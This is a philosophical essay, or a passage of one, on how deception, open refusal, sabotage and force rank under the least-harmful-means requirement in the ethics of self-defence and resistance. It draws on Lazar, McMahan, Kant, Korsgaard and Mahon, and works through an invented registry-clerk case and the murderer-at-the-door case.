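# Where deception ranks among means of resistance when only the least harmful means is allowed

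## What the least-harmful-means requirement compares

Moral and political philosophers commonly hold that people resisting an attacker or an unjust authority should use the least harmful means that would work, and turn to drastic means only as a last resort. This rule comes from the ethics of self-defence and war. Killing an attacker is wrong if breaking his arm would have stopped him. By the same reasoning, an official should not burn down the ministry to block an unjust order if objecting to the order would block it.

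Philosophers disagree about where deception belongs in this order. A lie usually causes no physical injury, which suggests that it belongs near the mild end, well below force. But some philosophers count lying among the gravest ways to treat a person, and others think a person should refuse openly before resorting to any lie. Choosing between these views depends on what the rule compares, which philosophers also dispute.

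### Necessity, last resort and proportionality

On the usual view, which Lazar sets out in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), self-defence is justified only if four conditions are met: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the target's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it. Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse, and McMahan complains in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that lawyers regularly do so.

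Proportionality forbids an act whose harm is excessive compared with the harm it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case in which Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on a carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Victoria must accept the slap, even though no gentler means would prevent it, because killing Angela would be disproportionate.

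The necessity requirement compares an act with other ways of reaching the same end. In McMahan's example, a soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 soldiers on the just side. The just side has two weapons that would certainly stop him. One would cause an injury from which he would soon recover, and the other would leave him in chronic pain for life. Either weapon would be proportionate, because chronic pain for one attacker is not excessive compared with the loss of 1,000 lives. But using the more harmful weapon would be wrong, because the less harmful one would also stop him.

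Just war theorists call necessity "last resort" when the question is whether to go to war at all. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) treats the two as the same condition, and shows that a war can meet this condition or proportionality without meeting both. A war may do tolerable damage for the good it achieves and still not be a last resort, because diplomacy would have achieved that good with less destruction. It may also be the only way to secure some good that is too small to be worth a war.

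The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war reads "last resort" as purely a comparison between means. If diplomacy is less harmful than war and at least as likely to avert the threat, war is not a last resort. If diplomacy is less harmful but also less likely to work, one has to ask whether the reduction in harm is large enough to make up for the lower chance of success. The phrase itself suggests trying every milder means first, and many people read it that way, according to *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015). Whether a resister must actually try milder means or only judge them inadequate is a separate dispute.

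Proportionality also involves a comparison, roughly with doing no harm. Lazar illustrates this with a case in which an attacker is about to break a man's wrist. The man's foot is on a pressure pad. If he leaves it there, a lethal dart will hit the attacker; if he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting the foot passes the test of necessity because it is the less harmful of his only two options. It is still disproportionate, even though he has no harmless option, because a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Such cases are rare. A person can nearly always do nothing, and then a harmful act must be preferable to doing nothing to count as necessary, so on Lazar's account a necessary act will also be proportionate.

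### The traditional rule and McMahan's counterexamples

The least-harmful-means requirement traditionally compares a defensive act only with alternatives that are at least as likely to succeed. As McMahan (2016) states it in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the act is unnecessary only if one of those alternatives would cause less harm.

German criminal law has such a rule, which Steinhoff (2015) defends in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*. Defenders may use whatever means promises to end the attack safely, immediately and conclusively. They need to consider a gentler means only if it promises to work just as well. Steinhoff adds that they may choose a gentler, riskier means but have no duty to do so.

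The traditional rule forbids very little. If one means is even slightly more effective than all the others, the rule can never exclude it, however much harm it does, so only proportionality can rule it out.

McMahan thinks the rule is mistaken and gives several cases against it. In the simplest, a woman can stop a would-be murderer for certain, either by breaking his arm or in a way that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. A broken finger is less harm than a broken arm, but she should break the arm because the attacker has made himself liable to that injury (he has lost his right against it by attacking) and the bystander has not. Lazar calls what she should minimise *morally weighted harm*, which is harm adjusted for who suffers it and how it comes about, so that a bystander's injury counts for more than an equal injury to a culpable attacker.

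Weighting the harms does not rescue the traditional rule. In one case, ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 people. A third party can kill all ten, which has a 99% chance of saving the hundred, or kill just one, which is certain to save them but will also kill two bystanders as a side effect. McMahan takes both courses to be proportionate. The traditional rule cannot exclude the second, since nothing else is as likely to succeed. But the extra percentage point saves only one more life in expectation, and the second course kills two innocent people. McMahan's verdict that the third party must accept the slightly worse odds looks right.

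Adding that attackers should always bear the harm does not fix the rule either. If a victim can save herself by killing a murderous attacker or by giving a bystander a painful bruise, she should bruise the bystander.

McMahan therefore proposes a *trade-off interpretation*, on which the necessary act is the one with the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. To find it, he takes the mildest option as the default and asks whether the extra harm of a harsher option would be proportionate to the loss it would avoid. Suppose a victim can kill her attacker and come away unhurt, or disarm him and come away bruised. Compared with disarming him, killing him would spare her only a bruise, which is not enough to justify killing. If disarming him would leave her with two broken legs, killing him could well be justified.

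He admits that option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because some considerations may apply to one pair but not another. If that happens with means of resistance, they can't all be ranked in a single order from mildest to gravest.

### Lazar's replacement

Lazar independently developed a similar view in more detail. He starts with a defender who can either disarm an attacker, which would break one of her ribs, or shoot her dead. Disarming has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender's life and shooting has a 0.9 chance. A rule based only on the harm inflicted would require disarming, even if its chance of success fell to 0.1. The traditional rule errs in the other direction, because it would permit the killing even if disarming had a 0.85 chance, only five percentage points lower than shooting. Lazar tries thresholds in between, such as "a sufficiently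 high chance" or "a similar or better chance", and finds that each one has counterexamples at its own boundary.

So he gives up thresholds. On his definition, a harmful act is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that it passes a comparison with every less harmful alternative. It passes if the extra protection it gives the victims justifies its extra risk of morally weighted harm. Write *I* for the morally weighted harm that an option risks inflicting and *P* for the harm it can be expected to prevent. Then a harsher option B passes against a milder option A only if

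*I*(B) − *I*(A) ≤ *P*(B) − *P*(A).

An option that inflicts 15 units of harm and prevents 14 fails the requirement if another option inflicts 10 and prevents 10, because the first adds five units of harm but only four of protection. The units are for illustration, since nobody has figures like these in a fight, and Lazar doesn't claim that anyone does.

Lazar's test depends on the evidence available to the defender. A man who shoots an attacker because he does not know that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them has not used unnecessary force. Several options can also pass the test at once. If shooting is more harmful than disarming but sufficiently more likely to work, the defender may do either.

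Steinhoff is unpersuaded. He imagines an attack that a defender is certain to survive by shooting but has only a 99% chance of surviving by using a taser. If morality demands the taser, then on average one innocent person dies in every hundred such attacks so that culpable attackers may live. Steinhoff asks why the innocent party should carry that risk. He also points out that Lazar calls the harsh rule implausible without arguing that it is, while allowing a defender to kill as many culpable attackers as survival requires.

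This complaint is fair when the harsher means harms only a would-be murderer. It has much less force when the means also harms others, such as McMahan's two bystanders, and Steinhoff leaves harm to bystanders to a separate justification. Resistance to a state affects many third parties, including colleagues who take the blame, strangers whose records burn, and officials who barely know what the order is for. Their presence is a good reason to prefer a test that weighs harm against effectiveness across the whole range of means.

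### The means that a resister can choose between

The defenders in these examples choose between guns, fists and tasers, but someone resisting an authority has more options. The economist Albert Hirschman identified three ways citizens can respond to wrongdoing by their government, which are leaving, complaining and complying, according to the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics' page on *When All Else Fails*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan adds a fourth, resistance, which includes many different means that must be distinguished before they can be ranked.

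*Voice* is objecting to those in charge, or appealing to a higher authority, through available channels. *Exit* is leaving the organisation, post or country instead of taking part. *Open refusal* is declining to do or say what an authority demands, without hiding the refusal. In all three cases, the authority knows that the person objects or will not cooperate.

*Concealment* is keeping a fact from someone without asserting anything false. *Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, by words or by conduct. *Lying* is a form of deception in which one asserts what one believes to be false. *False compliance* is appearing to obey while doing the task badly, slowly or not at all. *Sabotage* is damaging or obstructing an operation so that it fails, openly or in secret. *Coercion* is making someone act by physical force or by threat. These categories overlap. For example,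 a mechanic who loosens a bolt and then reports that the engine is in good condition has both committed sabotage and lied.

The best-known case for testing intuitions about these means involves only private individuals. Immanuel Kant made it famous in a 1797 essay. A man is hiding from a murderer in a friend's house, and the murderer comes to the door and asks the friend where the man is. The friend might plead with the murderer, refuse to answer, say something true but misleading, lie, or reach for a weapon.

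### Counting a lie that injures nobody

The theory is hard to apply to the friend at the door because McMahan, Lazar and Steinhoff write mainly about killing, maiming and bruising, and measure harm by bodily injury. A lie to the murderer causes him no bodily injury and, if it works, deprives him of nothing he had a right to, so it is unclear how much morally weighted harm it does.

Lazar holds that an option that does no harm does not have to satisfy necessity, because necessity is a limit on harming. A harmless lie, like polite objection or doing nothing, would therefore fall outside the test rather than pass it easily.

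Some passages in the same literature point towards a different answer. McMahan includes the infringement of rights, as well as the infliction of harm, among the bad effects that count in judging proportionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence distinguishes the harm a victim suffers from the wrong done to them, and discusses a proposal to give separate weight to avoiding wrongs. *Necessity and Liability*, an essay on whether people may use force to defend their honour, describes a bigot who flicks a woman's ear because he thinks her worth less than other people. The insult to her standing is worse than the flick, which barely hurts. The essay also suggests that some threats to a person's honour involve no harm at all.

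So the theory can include wrongs that cause no physical injury. But the encyclopedia and the essay discuss wrongs that an attacker threatens and how much force the victim may use to prevent them. Neither assesses how serious a wrong it is for the defender to lie.

Brennan's *When All Else Fails* comes closer. According to Sepe's review, the book starts from the principles of physical self-defence and extends them to lying, sabotage, theft and destruction. Brennan argues that a person may stop an official by any means they could permissibly use to stop a private wrongdoer in the same circumstances. But Brennan takes no stand on whether better alternatives are available in practice, as a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, also titled *When All Else Fails*, notes. The book therefore treats deception, sabotage and force as permissible when necessary, but leaves open how they rank against each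 other.

### The registry clerk

An invented case shows how much depends on that order. A clerk in a population registry receives instructions to list 20 people for deportation. The clerk knows the deportations are wrongful. Whatever the clerk does will save either all 20 or no one. The chances below are also invented and represent the clerk's own reasonable estimates.

| What the clerk does | Chance of saving all 20 | People saved in expectation | Cost to others |
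|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to a superior (voice) | 5% | 1 | None |
| Resigns (exit) | 5% | 1 | None |
| Refuses openly (open refusal) | 20% | 4 | None |
| Hands in a false list (deception) | 70% | 14 | No injury, but superiors believe something false |
| Burns the files (sabotage) | 75% | 15 | Loss of unrelated records |

The false list names people who have died or already left the country, so nobody is deported in place of the 20. It is a written lie and a case of false compliance. Burning the files involves no deception, because the clerk does it openly.

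Under the traditional rule, an option fails only if another is less harmful and at least as likely to succeed. If harm is counted as in the self-defence literature, the lie weighs little or nothing and the lost records weigh something. Objecting and resigning are equally likely to succeed and neither hurts anyone, so neither excludes the other. Open refusal is more likely to work than both, but it cannot be less harmful, since they do no harm. Only the fire is more effective than the false list, and it does more damage. No other option is as effective as the fire. The rule therefore eliminates none of the options, and the clerk could satisfy it by merely objecting or by burning the archive.

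McMahan also gives a stricter wording, on which the defender must choose among the options with the highest chance of success. On that wording, the clerk would have to burn the files, even though burning them is only five percentage points more likely to succeed than the false list.

Lazar's comparison is more discriminating because it weighs the extra protection each option gives against the extra harm it does. The false list saves ten more people in expectation than open refusal does, 14 against 4. The clerk has to ask whether deceiving a superior is so serious that sparing ten people a wrongful deportation would not justify it. Burning the files saves only one more person in expectation than the false list, 15 against 14, but strangers lose their birth certificates, their proof of marriage and perhaps their claim to a pension.

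None of this shows that the clerk *must* go beyond refusing. Necessity limits harmful acts, and open refusal harms nobody. Still, the clerk differs from a defender who accepts some personal risk to spare an attacker, because the clerk's restraint puts the 20 at risk. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend someone may not choose the gentler means when doing so leaves the victim worse off. If the clerk has such a duty, he or she also needs a justification for stopping at refusal.

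The result now depends on how bad the lie is, measured in wrongful deportations. Suppose that losing the records is as bad as three wrongful deportations. The false list passes against open refusal as long as the lie counts as no more than ten. If the lie counts as zero, burning the files fails against the false list, since it adds three units of harm to save one more person. If the lie counts as two, burning the files adds only one unit of harm to save that person, and just passes. If the lie counts as more than three, burning the files is both less harmful and more likely to work, so even the traditional rule excludes the false list.

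## The view that deception is milder than force

The registry clerk's choice depended on how bad the lie was, which the ethics of self-defence did not settle. Many philosophers and jurists would say it was not very bad. They note that people may use force, sometimes lethal force, against an attacker, and that misleading him is gentler than shooting him.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave this thought its classic form in *Methods of Ethics*. He asked whether ordinary morality treats hearing the truth as a right that a person can forfeit, as people forfeit the right to personal security while they are attacking others. If we may even kill in defence of ourselves and others, Sidgwick wrote, "it seems strange if we may not lie" when a lie would protect us better. He claimed only that common sense does not decisively prohibit such lies.

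A century later Sissela Bok relied on the same argument in her book *Lying*. Where force is right, she wrote, a lie should be "equally, perhaps at times more, permissible". Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, collects her statements of it, following a reconstruction by the philosopher Joseph Betz. Betz complains that Bok never gives the argument more than a sentence or defends it. Applied to the friend whose door the murderer knocks on, it runs as follows:

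1. The friend may kill the murderer if nothing milder will save the man in the house.
2. A lie will save him.
3. The lie will harm the murderer less than killing him would.
4. Anyone who may use a graver means to an end may use a lighter means to the same end.
5. So the friend may lie.

### Testing the premises

Few people apart from pacifists deny that the friend may kill if there is no other way. It is less clear whether a lie would work. The objection is that if everyone knew that people may lie to murderers, murderers would stop believing them and the permission would be useless.

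Sidgwick gives three answers. First, losing this kind of trust might be good, because people who ask questions they have no right to ask would then expect lies, and secrets would be safer. He sees no reason to protect "the security which rogues now derive from the veracity of honest men". Second, deception can work even when people expect it, because they don't form beliefs by reason alone. Jurors know that a barrister has to put the client's case, yet a skilful one can still convince them that he believes the client is innocent. Third, a person may sometimes act in a way that would be harmful if everyone did it, provided he knows that others don't and has good grounds for thinking his act will not spread the practice.

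Kant raised a different doubt with an example that Korsgaard (1986) quotes in *The Right to Lie*. The friend tells the murderer that the man is out, not knowing that the man has just slipped away, and the murderer leaves and meets him in the street. Kant thinks the liar might justly bear the blame for the death. But the friend had no reason to expect this, and a truthful answer could have turned out just as badly. On Lazar's version of necessity, which depends on the defender's evidence, the lie was still a reasonable choice.

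The premise about harm is true of most lies the friend might tell, because the murderer walks away unhurt and loses only the chance to commit a murder. But some lies are dangerous. If the friend says the man has gone next door, the neighbours are in danger. If the friend sends the murderer across a bridge that is about to collapse, the lie may kill him.

The principle that permission to use a more harmful means covers a less harmful one is false as a general rule. A landlord may evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent, but may not open her letters to find out where the money went, even though eviction would hurt her far more. This is because the lease gives the landlord the power to evict her but no right to open her letters.

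The friend's case is better than the landlord's. The friend may kill the murderer because the murderer must be stopped and is responsible for the threat. Those reasons support anything that would stop him, including a lie, unless lying is wrong for some reason that his conduct does not remove. Betz thinks there is such a reason, and offers a case in which the police may kill a fugitive but may not lie to him. Sidgwick and Bok therefore give a good argument for a presumption in favour of the lie. An opponent can defeat that presumption only by showing what else is wrong with the lie.

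### Why necessity may forbid force

The argument so far shows that the friend *may* lie. Necessity also implies the stronger claim that if the friend has both a loaded gun and a story the murderer would believe, the friend must not shoot.

This follows from Lazar's comparison. When the lie would work as well as the gun, using the gun does much more harm without giving any more protection, so it fails. The gun also fails under the traditional rule.

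If the gun is more reliable, the answer depends on how much more. Suppose that shooting is certain to save the man and certain to kill the murderer. Suppose also that the murderer's death, because he is culpable, weighs one fifth as much as his victim's. Write *p* for the lie's chance of success and *L* for the weight of the lie itself, as a fraction of the victim's death. Shooting then passes against lying only if

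0.2 − *L* ≤ 1 − *p*.

If the lie weighs nothing, the friend may shoot only when the lie has at most an 80% chance of working. If the lie weighs 0.05, the threshold rises to 85%, so shooting becomes a little easier to justify. The order of the two means reverses only if the lie's weight, *L*, is greater than 0.2, which would make lying to the murderer worse than killing him. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers the order reverses only if lying is worse than killing. An opponent who wants the friend to shoot when a lie would work equally well must hold either that lying is worse than shooting or that the friend may not lie at all.

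Steinhoff would not accept the 80% threshold, and would require the friend to lie instead of shooting only if the lie is just as safe. In practice the difference may be small, because the friend can usually still use force if the lie fails. The friend can say that nobody is home while holding the gun behind the door, and shoot if the murderer pushes past. Compared with shooting immediately, lying first adds little risk unless it gives the murderer time to draw a weapon.

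This reasoning has a gap, because an option makes force unnecessary only if the defender is entitled to take it. The friend could perhaps save the man by handing over a different victim, but nobody would say that this makes shooting the murderer unnecessary. Someone who thinks all lying is wrong will treat the lie the same way and count force as the mildest means the friend may use. The necessity requirement therefore rules out force in favour of a lie only if another argument shows that the lie is permissible, which the argument from Sidgwick and Bok is meant to do.

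Nor does necessity oblige the friend to lie, any more than it obliges the clerk to go beyond refusing.

### Vattel on stratagems and sieges

The case for deception is stronger still in war, where force kills on a larger scale and many of the dead have done nothing wrong. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, again reasons from the graver means to the lighter one in the third book of *The Law of Nations*. He argues that if a commander may lawfully seek an advantage by open force, he may also seek it by misleading the enemy. Vattel adds that humanity obliges us to prefer the gentlest methods of pursuing our rights, so if a feint would capture a fortress, it is better and more commendable than a bloody siege.

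A siege starves the townspeople and kills soldiers on both sides. The feint spares all of them, so the difference in morally weighted harm is far larger than in the friend's case, where the gun threatens only a murderer. Even if deceiving the garrison's commander is a serious wrong, it is hard to believe that it outweighs starving the townspeople.

This reasoning covers only deception that replaces force, and in one of Vattel's own examples the deception was meant to help an attack succeed. William III discovered that one of his secretaries was sending reports to the French general, the duke of Luxembourg. He had the man arrested in secret and made him write that the allies would be out foraging in strength the next day. William hoped that Luxembourg would mistake the approaching army for a foraging party, and launched a surprise attack at Steinkirk. The French reacted quickly and the attack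 failed. Had it succeeded, the letter might have shortened the battle or saved allied lives, but its purpose was to help one army kill members of another. Vattel counts this as a lawful stratagem, and it may have been one, but it can't be justified on the ground that a feint makes a siege unnecessary.

Vattel also limits the argument in two ways. He excludes perfidy, because enemies who could not rely on each other's word could never make peace. And he grants that open force is sometimes preferable when it is sure to win, because an enemy who has lost a pitched battle is more likely to accept defeat than one who has lost to a trick. A trick that does less harm than force in one battle may therefore do more harm over the whole war.

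### Whether an aggressor has a right to the truth

Vattel could treat a feint as a mild measure partly because he did not count every deliberate falsehood as a lie. He called a falsehood a lie only when the speaker had a duty to be truthful, and used the Latin *falsiloquium*, or "false speaking", for the rest.

The idea goes back at least to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *What is Lawful in War*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace. For Grotius, a lie in the strict sense violates the right to "liberty of judgment" of the person it is told to. People tacitly agree to respect this right when they use language, because words would be useless if nobody had to use them honestly. The right can lapse, so Grotius finds no lie in telling stories to children, who cannot yet judge for themselves, or in deceiving someone who would plainly be glad of it afterwards.

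Grotius also allows a falsehood when it is the *only* means of saving an innocent life or of turning someone away from a terrible crime. If the friend could overpower the murderer, the falsehood would not be the only means, and Grotius's exception, as worded, would not apply. So he less clearly supports the view that deception is milder than force than he first appears to. He also excludes promises and oaths, because a promise gives even an enemy a new right to have it kept. The friend may therefore tell the murderer that the man is not there, but may not swear to it.

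Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French political writer, turned the idea into a general principle and so started his dispute with Kant over lying to the murderer at the door. Constant thought society could not survive with an absolute duty to tell the truth or with no such duty, so he looked for an intermediate principle that would make the duty workable. He reasoned that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

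Constant's principle that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others excuses too many lies. Suppose an employer asks a referee whether an applicant stole from her last job. An honest answer will harm the applicant, but the employer surely has a right to it. Constant needs to say that nobody has a right to a truth that he will use to *wrong* others. Under this version, the employer has a right to an honest answer and the murderer still does not.

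According to Mahon, Bok agrees that the friend may deceive the murderer but thinks that the friend tells a justified lie. In her view, redefining lying to exclude this case is not forthright, and it relies on a "right to the truth" that itself needs defending. The dispute matters less for the ranking of means than it seems to. Grotius and Constant give the falsehood no weight as a wrong to the murderer, while Bok gives it some weight but thinks that saving a life outweighs it.

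The claim about rights also cannot show by itself that lying to a murderer at the door is milder than shooting him. He has lost his right not to be killed along with any right to the truth, so neither act would violate his rights. Lying is milder because he survives it. The ranking therefore depends on harm, and the loss of any right to the truth only removes one objection to lying.

In his reply to Constant, Kant himself grants that someone who falsifies an answer does no wrong to the person who unjustly forces it out of him. He argues that the lie wrongs humanity in general, because each falsehood weakens trust in declarations, and contracts and all the rights based on them depend on that trust.

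### Korsgaard's two levels

Korsgaard finds an attractive ideal behind Kant's position, which can look like mere stubbornness, but she argues that morality should sometimes depart from that ideal. Her account uses two versions of Kant's supreme moral principle.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. It rules out borrowing money on a false promise, because nobody would lend if everyone did so. It permits lying to the murderer, because the lie would still deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers and said so publicly. He has to hide his purpose when he asks questions, so he assumes that the friend takes him for an ordinary caller and will answer honestly.

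The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means, which Korsgaard explains through the idea of possible assent. A person can agree to what someone is doing only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. She lacks that power when she is forced and that knowledge when she is deceived. A lender who sees through a false promise and still hands over the money is making a gift, not accepting the promise. Nobody can assent to a deception as such, so every lie is wrong under this formula, including the friend's.

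Korsgaard reconciles the two results with a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. Ideal theory describes how people should act when everyone complies with justice, while non-ideal theory deals with war, punishment and opposition to unjust regimes. She proposes that the Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live by in ordinary life. When living by it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law remains the minimum that no one may breach. The murderer is counting on the friend's honesty as he might count on an unlocked door, and the friend may refuse to help him in this way.

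Korsgaard thinks the friend *ought* to lie, both out of a duty to help others and out of self-respect. But she thinks the ideal still matters. The friend may reasonably regret having had to lie, and the ideal helps to decide which of the remaining options is least bad.

For Korsgaard, whether someone may lie to an aggressor depends on his methods, not directly on his purposes. In one of her cases, a philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money. A householder who sees through the pretence may lie to him too, although there is no good reason to do so. If the murderer announces that he has come to kill, he has deceived nobody, and Korsgaard thinks the friend's only recourse is to refuse to answer. The friend may lie only if the murderer uses force to extort a reply.

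The registry clerk's superiors ordered the list of deportees openly, so on Korsgaard's account the clerk can justify a false list only as an answer to coercion, not to deceit. It plausibly is an answer to coercion if refusal would mean prison. If the clerk could refuse and lose nothing, Korsgaard's account gives much less support to the lie, however wicked the deportations are.

### The charge that Kant is inconsistent

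Other philosophers think that Kant's views on force commit him to allowing the lie. Prokofiev (2009), in *Kant, Deception, the Use of Force*, argues that justifying force and justifying deception raise the same moral question. He concludes that Kant, who accepts that force is permissible in some situations, is inconsistent to reject lies told for philanthropic reasons. *Kant und das Recht der Lüge* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's other writings and lectures, relying on the need for self-defence and on a duty to humanity. Korsgaard quotes a supporting passage from the lectures, in which Kant says that when someone cannot protect himself by keeping silent, "my lie is a weapon of defense".

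Kant's own conduct makes his position look even stranger. In *Об оправданности лжи из человеколюбия*, a Russian essay on lying out of love for humanity, Artemyeva (2008) describes how he responded when King Frederick William II wanted him to stop criticising Christianity. Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to give up lecturing and speaking on religion. He knew that the king did not have long to live, and considered himself free of the promise once the king was dead. He saw nothing wrong with having misled the censors without saying anything false.

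Artemyeva points out that the friend at the door has no such way out. The murderer's question calls for a yes or a no, and silence would reveal that the man is inside. She concludes that a lie can be the least of the available evils, but that it is still an evil.

Prokofiev's charge that Kant contradicts himself depends on the claim that force and deception raise exactly the same question. Kant can deny this because he thinks a lie damages the trust on which contracts depend, while a blow to the murderer's head does not. If he is right, he can consistently permit the blow and forbid the lie. Sidgwick's remark about rogues suggests that Kant is wrong, at least about this lie, since the only trust at stake is a murderer's confidence that honest people will help him. But Kant would then be mistaken about the effects of lying rather than inconsistent.

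### Whether force and deception share a scale

Calling force "graver" and a lie "lighter" assumes that they differ in degree, but they may differ in kind, since a blow injures the body and a lie interferes with someone's beliefs. If these are separate ways of mistreating a person, with no common measure, then we cannot infer from a permission to do one whether the other is permitted, and Bok's argument fails at its first step.

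A defender of this view can reply that the ranking depends only on how much harm each means does, and that people compare unlike harms all the time. Courts, for example, award damages for both broken legs and ruined reputations. On any plausible view of what makes a life go well, a murderer who goes home with a false belief is better off than one who is dead. Mahon's claim that deception is worse than coercion doesn't contradict this, because he compares cases in which the two do equal harm.

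This reply works well for the gun. It doesn't show that all deception is milder than all force, because some lies do more harm than some blows. The friend could get the murderer to leave by falsely telling him that his daughter has just been in a car crash, which would hurt him more than a push would.

The reply must also account for harm to people other than the murderer. Sidgwick thought we can decide when a well-meant deception is permissible only by weighing its benefits against the damage it does to "mutual confidence". Vattel likewise allows an army to shoot an enemy soldier but not to poison him, though the soldier dies either way, because he thinks poisoning endangers everyone's safety. A comparison based on harm can include such effects, but they vary with the lie and with who learns of it, so the comparison cannot give deception the same rank in every case.

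The view is harder to defend when the force is mild. Suppose the friend could certainly get rid of the murderer with either a harmless lie or a shove that leaves a bruise. If only harm counts, the friend must lie. Yet Cardinal Newman thought the right response to such a man was "to knock the man down, and to call out for the police". Korsgaard cites him with some sympathy, though she agrees that lying is often better because force risks injury. But where the friend can avoid seriously hurting the murderer, she thinks it "cleaner" to kick him off the porch, since that treats him more like a human being. If she and Newman are right, a harmless lie can still wrong a person, and that wrong can be worse than a bruise.

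## The view that deception wrongs a person more deeply than force

If a harmless lie can wrong someone more than a bruise does, deception must be wrong for some reason besides the damage it causes. Mahon gives the fullest defence of this idea. He starts from Kantian ethics, which treats force and deception as the two basic ways of violating a person's autonomy, or capacity to decide for herself what to do. Mahon thinks deception is the worse of the two, though many Kantians assume that force is.

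He rejects two theses. The *Moral Asymmetry Thesis* holds that coercion is morally worse than deception, all else being equal. It implies that a mugger who takes a wallet by force acts worse than a trickster who gets it by deceiving the owner. The *Moral Entailment Thesis* holds that wherever coercion is permissible, deception is permissible too, all else being equal. Bok's argument that a person who may use force may also lie depends on something like the second thesis.

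By "all else being equal" Mahon means, at a minimum, that both acts leave the victim equally badly off. He counts physical, financial and psychological harm, but not moral or spiritual harm. So he would compare a lie that costs someone £50 with a threat that costs her £50 and distresses her no more than the lie does, but not with shooting her.

Someone can deny the entailment thesis without opposing all lies. She may hold only that a permission to lie needs its own argument, and that a permission to use force can't provide it. Mahon goes further and argues that deception, unlike coercion, is always wrong on Kantian grounds.

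Mahon first has to show that deception is not itself a kind of coercion. Bok writes that deceit and violence can both coerce people, and the philosopher Lars Svendsen calls lying a form of coercion because it transfers power from the hearer to the liar. If they were right, a lie might be a gentle kind of force, and anyone who may use the rough kind could surely use the gentle kind. Mahon replies that coercion either overpowers someone, as when kidnappers carry him off, or makes the consequences of refusing too bad, as when a highwayman demands his money or his life. Deception instead changes what he thinks he is doing. Mahon is right, but the difference between overpowering people and threatening them causes problems for his own arguments.

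### The victim who does not know

Mahon takes his argument about awareness from the philosopher Jovan Babić, who argues in *Die Pflicht nicht zu lügen* ("The Duty Not to Lie") that deception is in one strong sense worse than force. A man who gives in to a threat acts against his will, but he still decides to give in because he judges that refusing would be worse for him, whereas a man who believes a lie approves of something he never chose. Babić concludes that the coerced man is in a sense freer than the deceived one.

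Mahon illustrates this with two thefts. A bank teller who hands money to an armed robber knows that she is carrying out the robber's will, and may resist if she gets the chance. A donor who gives a con artist money for a new church roof doesn't think of resisting, because she doesn't know there is anything to resist.

This argument works best when it compares lies with threats, and less well when it compares them with force that overpowers people. A kidnapper who chloroforms a sleeping man leaves him as unaware as the donor and even more helpless. Mahon accepts that some victims of force are unaware too, but answers that the victim of deception also holds a false belief and unknowingly takes part in the plan, like a spy who mistakes enemy agents waiting at an airport for her own team and hands them her bags. The objection to deception then becomes that the victim helps carry out the plan,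 rather than that she doesn't know what is happening.

Killing is an even harder case for the awareness argument. A man whom the police shoot dead may know what is happening, but he can make no later choices. The murderer who leaves the friend's house believing a lie may learn the truth that evening and decide what to do about it. Mahon can reply that he holds harm equal, so a killing should be compared only with a lie that causes death. This protects his thesis, but then the awareness argument doesn't show that the friend should choose a gun over an ordinary lie.

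Awareness can also burden the victim. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White (2017) describes a case in which Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry. Green already has a duty not to beat Brown up. By making the beating depend on where Brown goes, she makes him responsible for preventing it, which should never have been his job. The threat can wrong him in this way only because he knows about it. The donor who believes the story about the church roof carries no such burden.

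White's account does not condemn every threat, however. A coach may tell her players they will run laps if they are late, because she is entitled to make them run. Similarly, if the friend may shoot the murderer once he forces his way in, warning him of this does not shift any of the friend's responsibility onto him. Threatening an aggressor may therefore do him no wrong, and Mahon can fairly ask whether the same is true of lying to him.

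Babić himself gives a reason to doubt that the victim of a lie is helpless. Following Kant, he says that when someone merely states his thoughts, the hearer remains free to believe him or not. He concludes that a lie as such violates nobody's legal rights and that nobody may use force to prevent it. But a hearer who is free to doubt is not entirely an instrument of the liar's will. The murderer, for example, can ask a neighbour, or come back later and look through the window.

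### The use of the hearer's own reason

In a footnote to *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard gives a more careful version of the complaint that a deceived person helps to carry out the deception. Someone who uses force ignores his victim's ability to reason, while a liar makes use of it, since a lie would not work on a creature that couldn't reason. The friend could push the murderer off the porch as if he were a wardrobe, but a lie will get rid of him only if he concludes that there is no point in staying.

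This is a real difference, but it does not show that lying is worse. Threats also use the victim's reason, because the highwayman relies on the traveller to see that his life is worth more than his purse. Honest persuasion uses the hearer's reason too, and it wrongs nobody. The complaint must therefore be that a liar *corrupts* the hearer's reasoning with false information. It isn't obvious that this is more disrespectful than ignoring his reasoning and dragging him away.

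Korsgaard says only that it is "arguable" that lies are the deeper violation, and adds that force may be wrong in a further way, because it risks injury. In the main text, which is about lies told for the hearer's own good, she says that lies and force are "wrong in exactly the same way". She thinks such lies are justified only in the same kinds of cases as force, for example when someone is out of his mind and not merely upset.

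Her view rules out many lies that people tell without hesitation. But it ranks deception and force equally, so it gives the friend no reason to shoot a murderer whom a lie would turn away.

### Whether anyone can agree to deception

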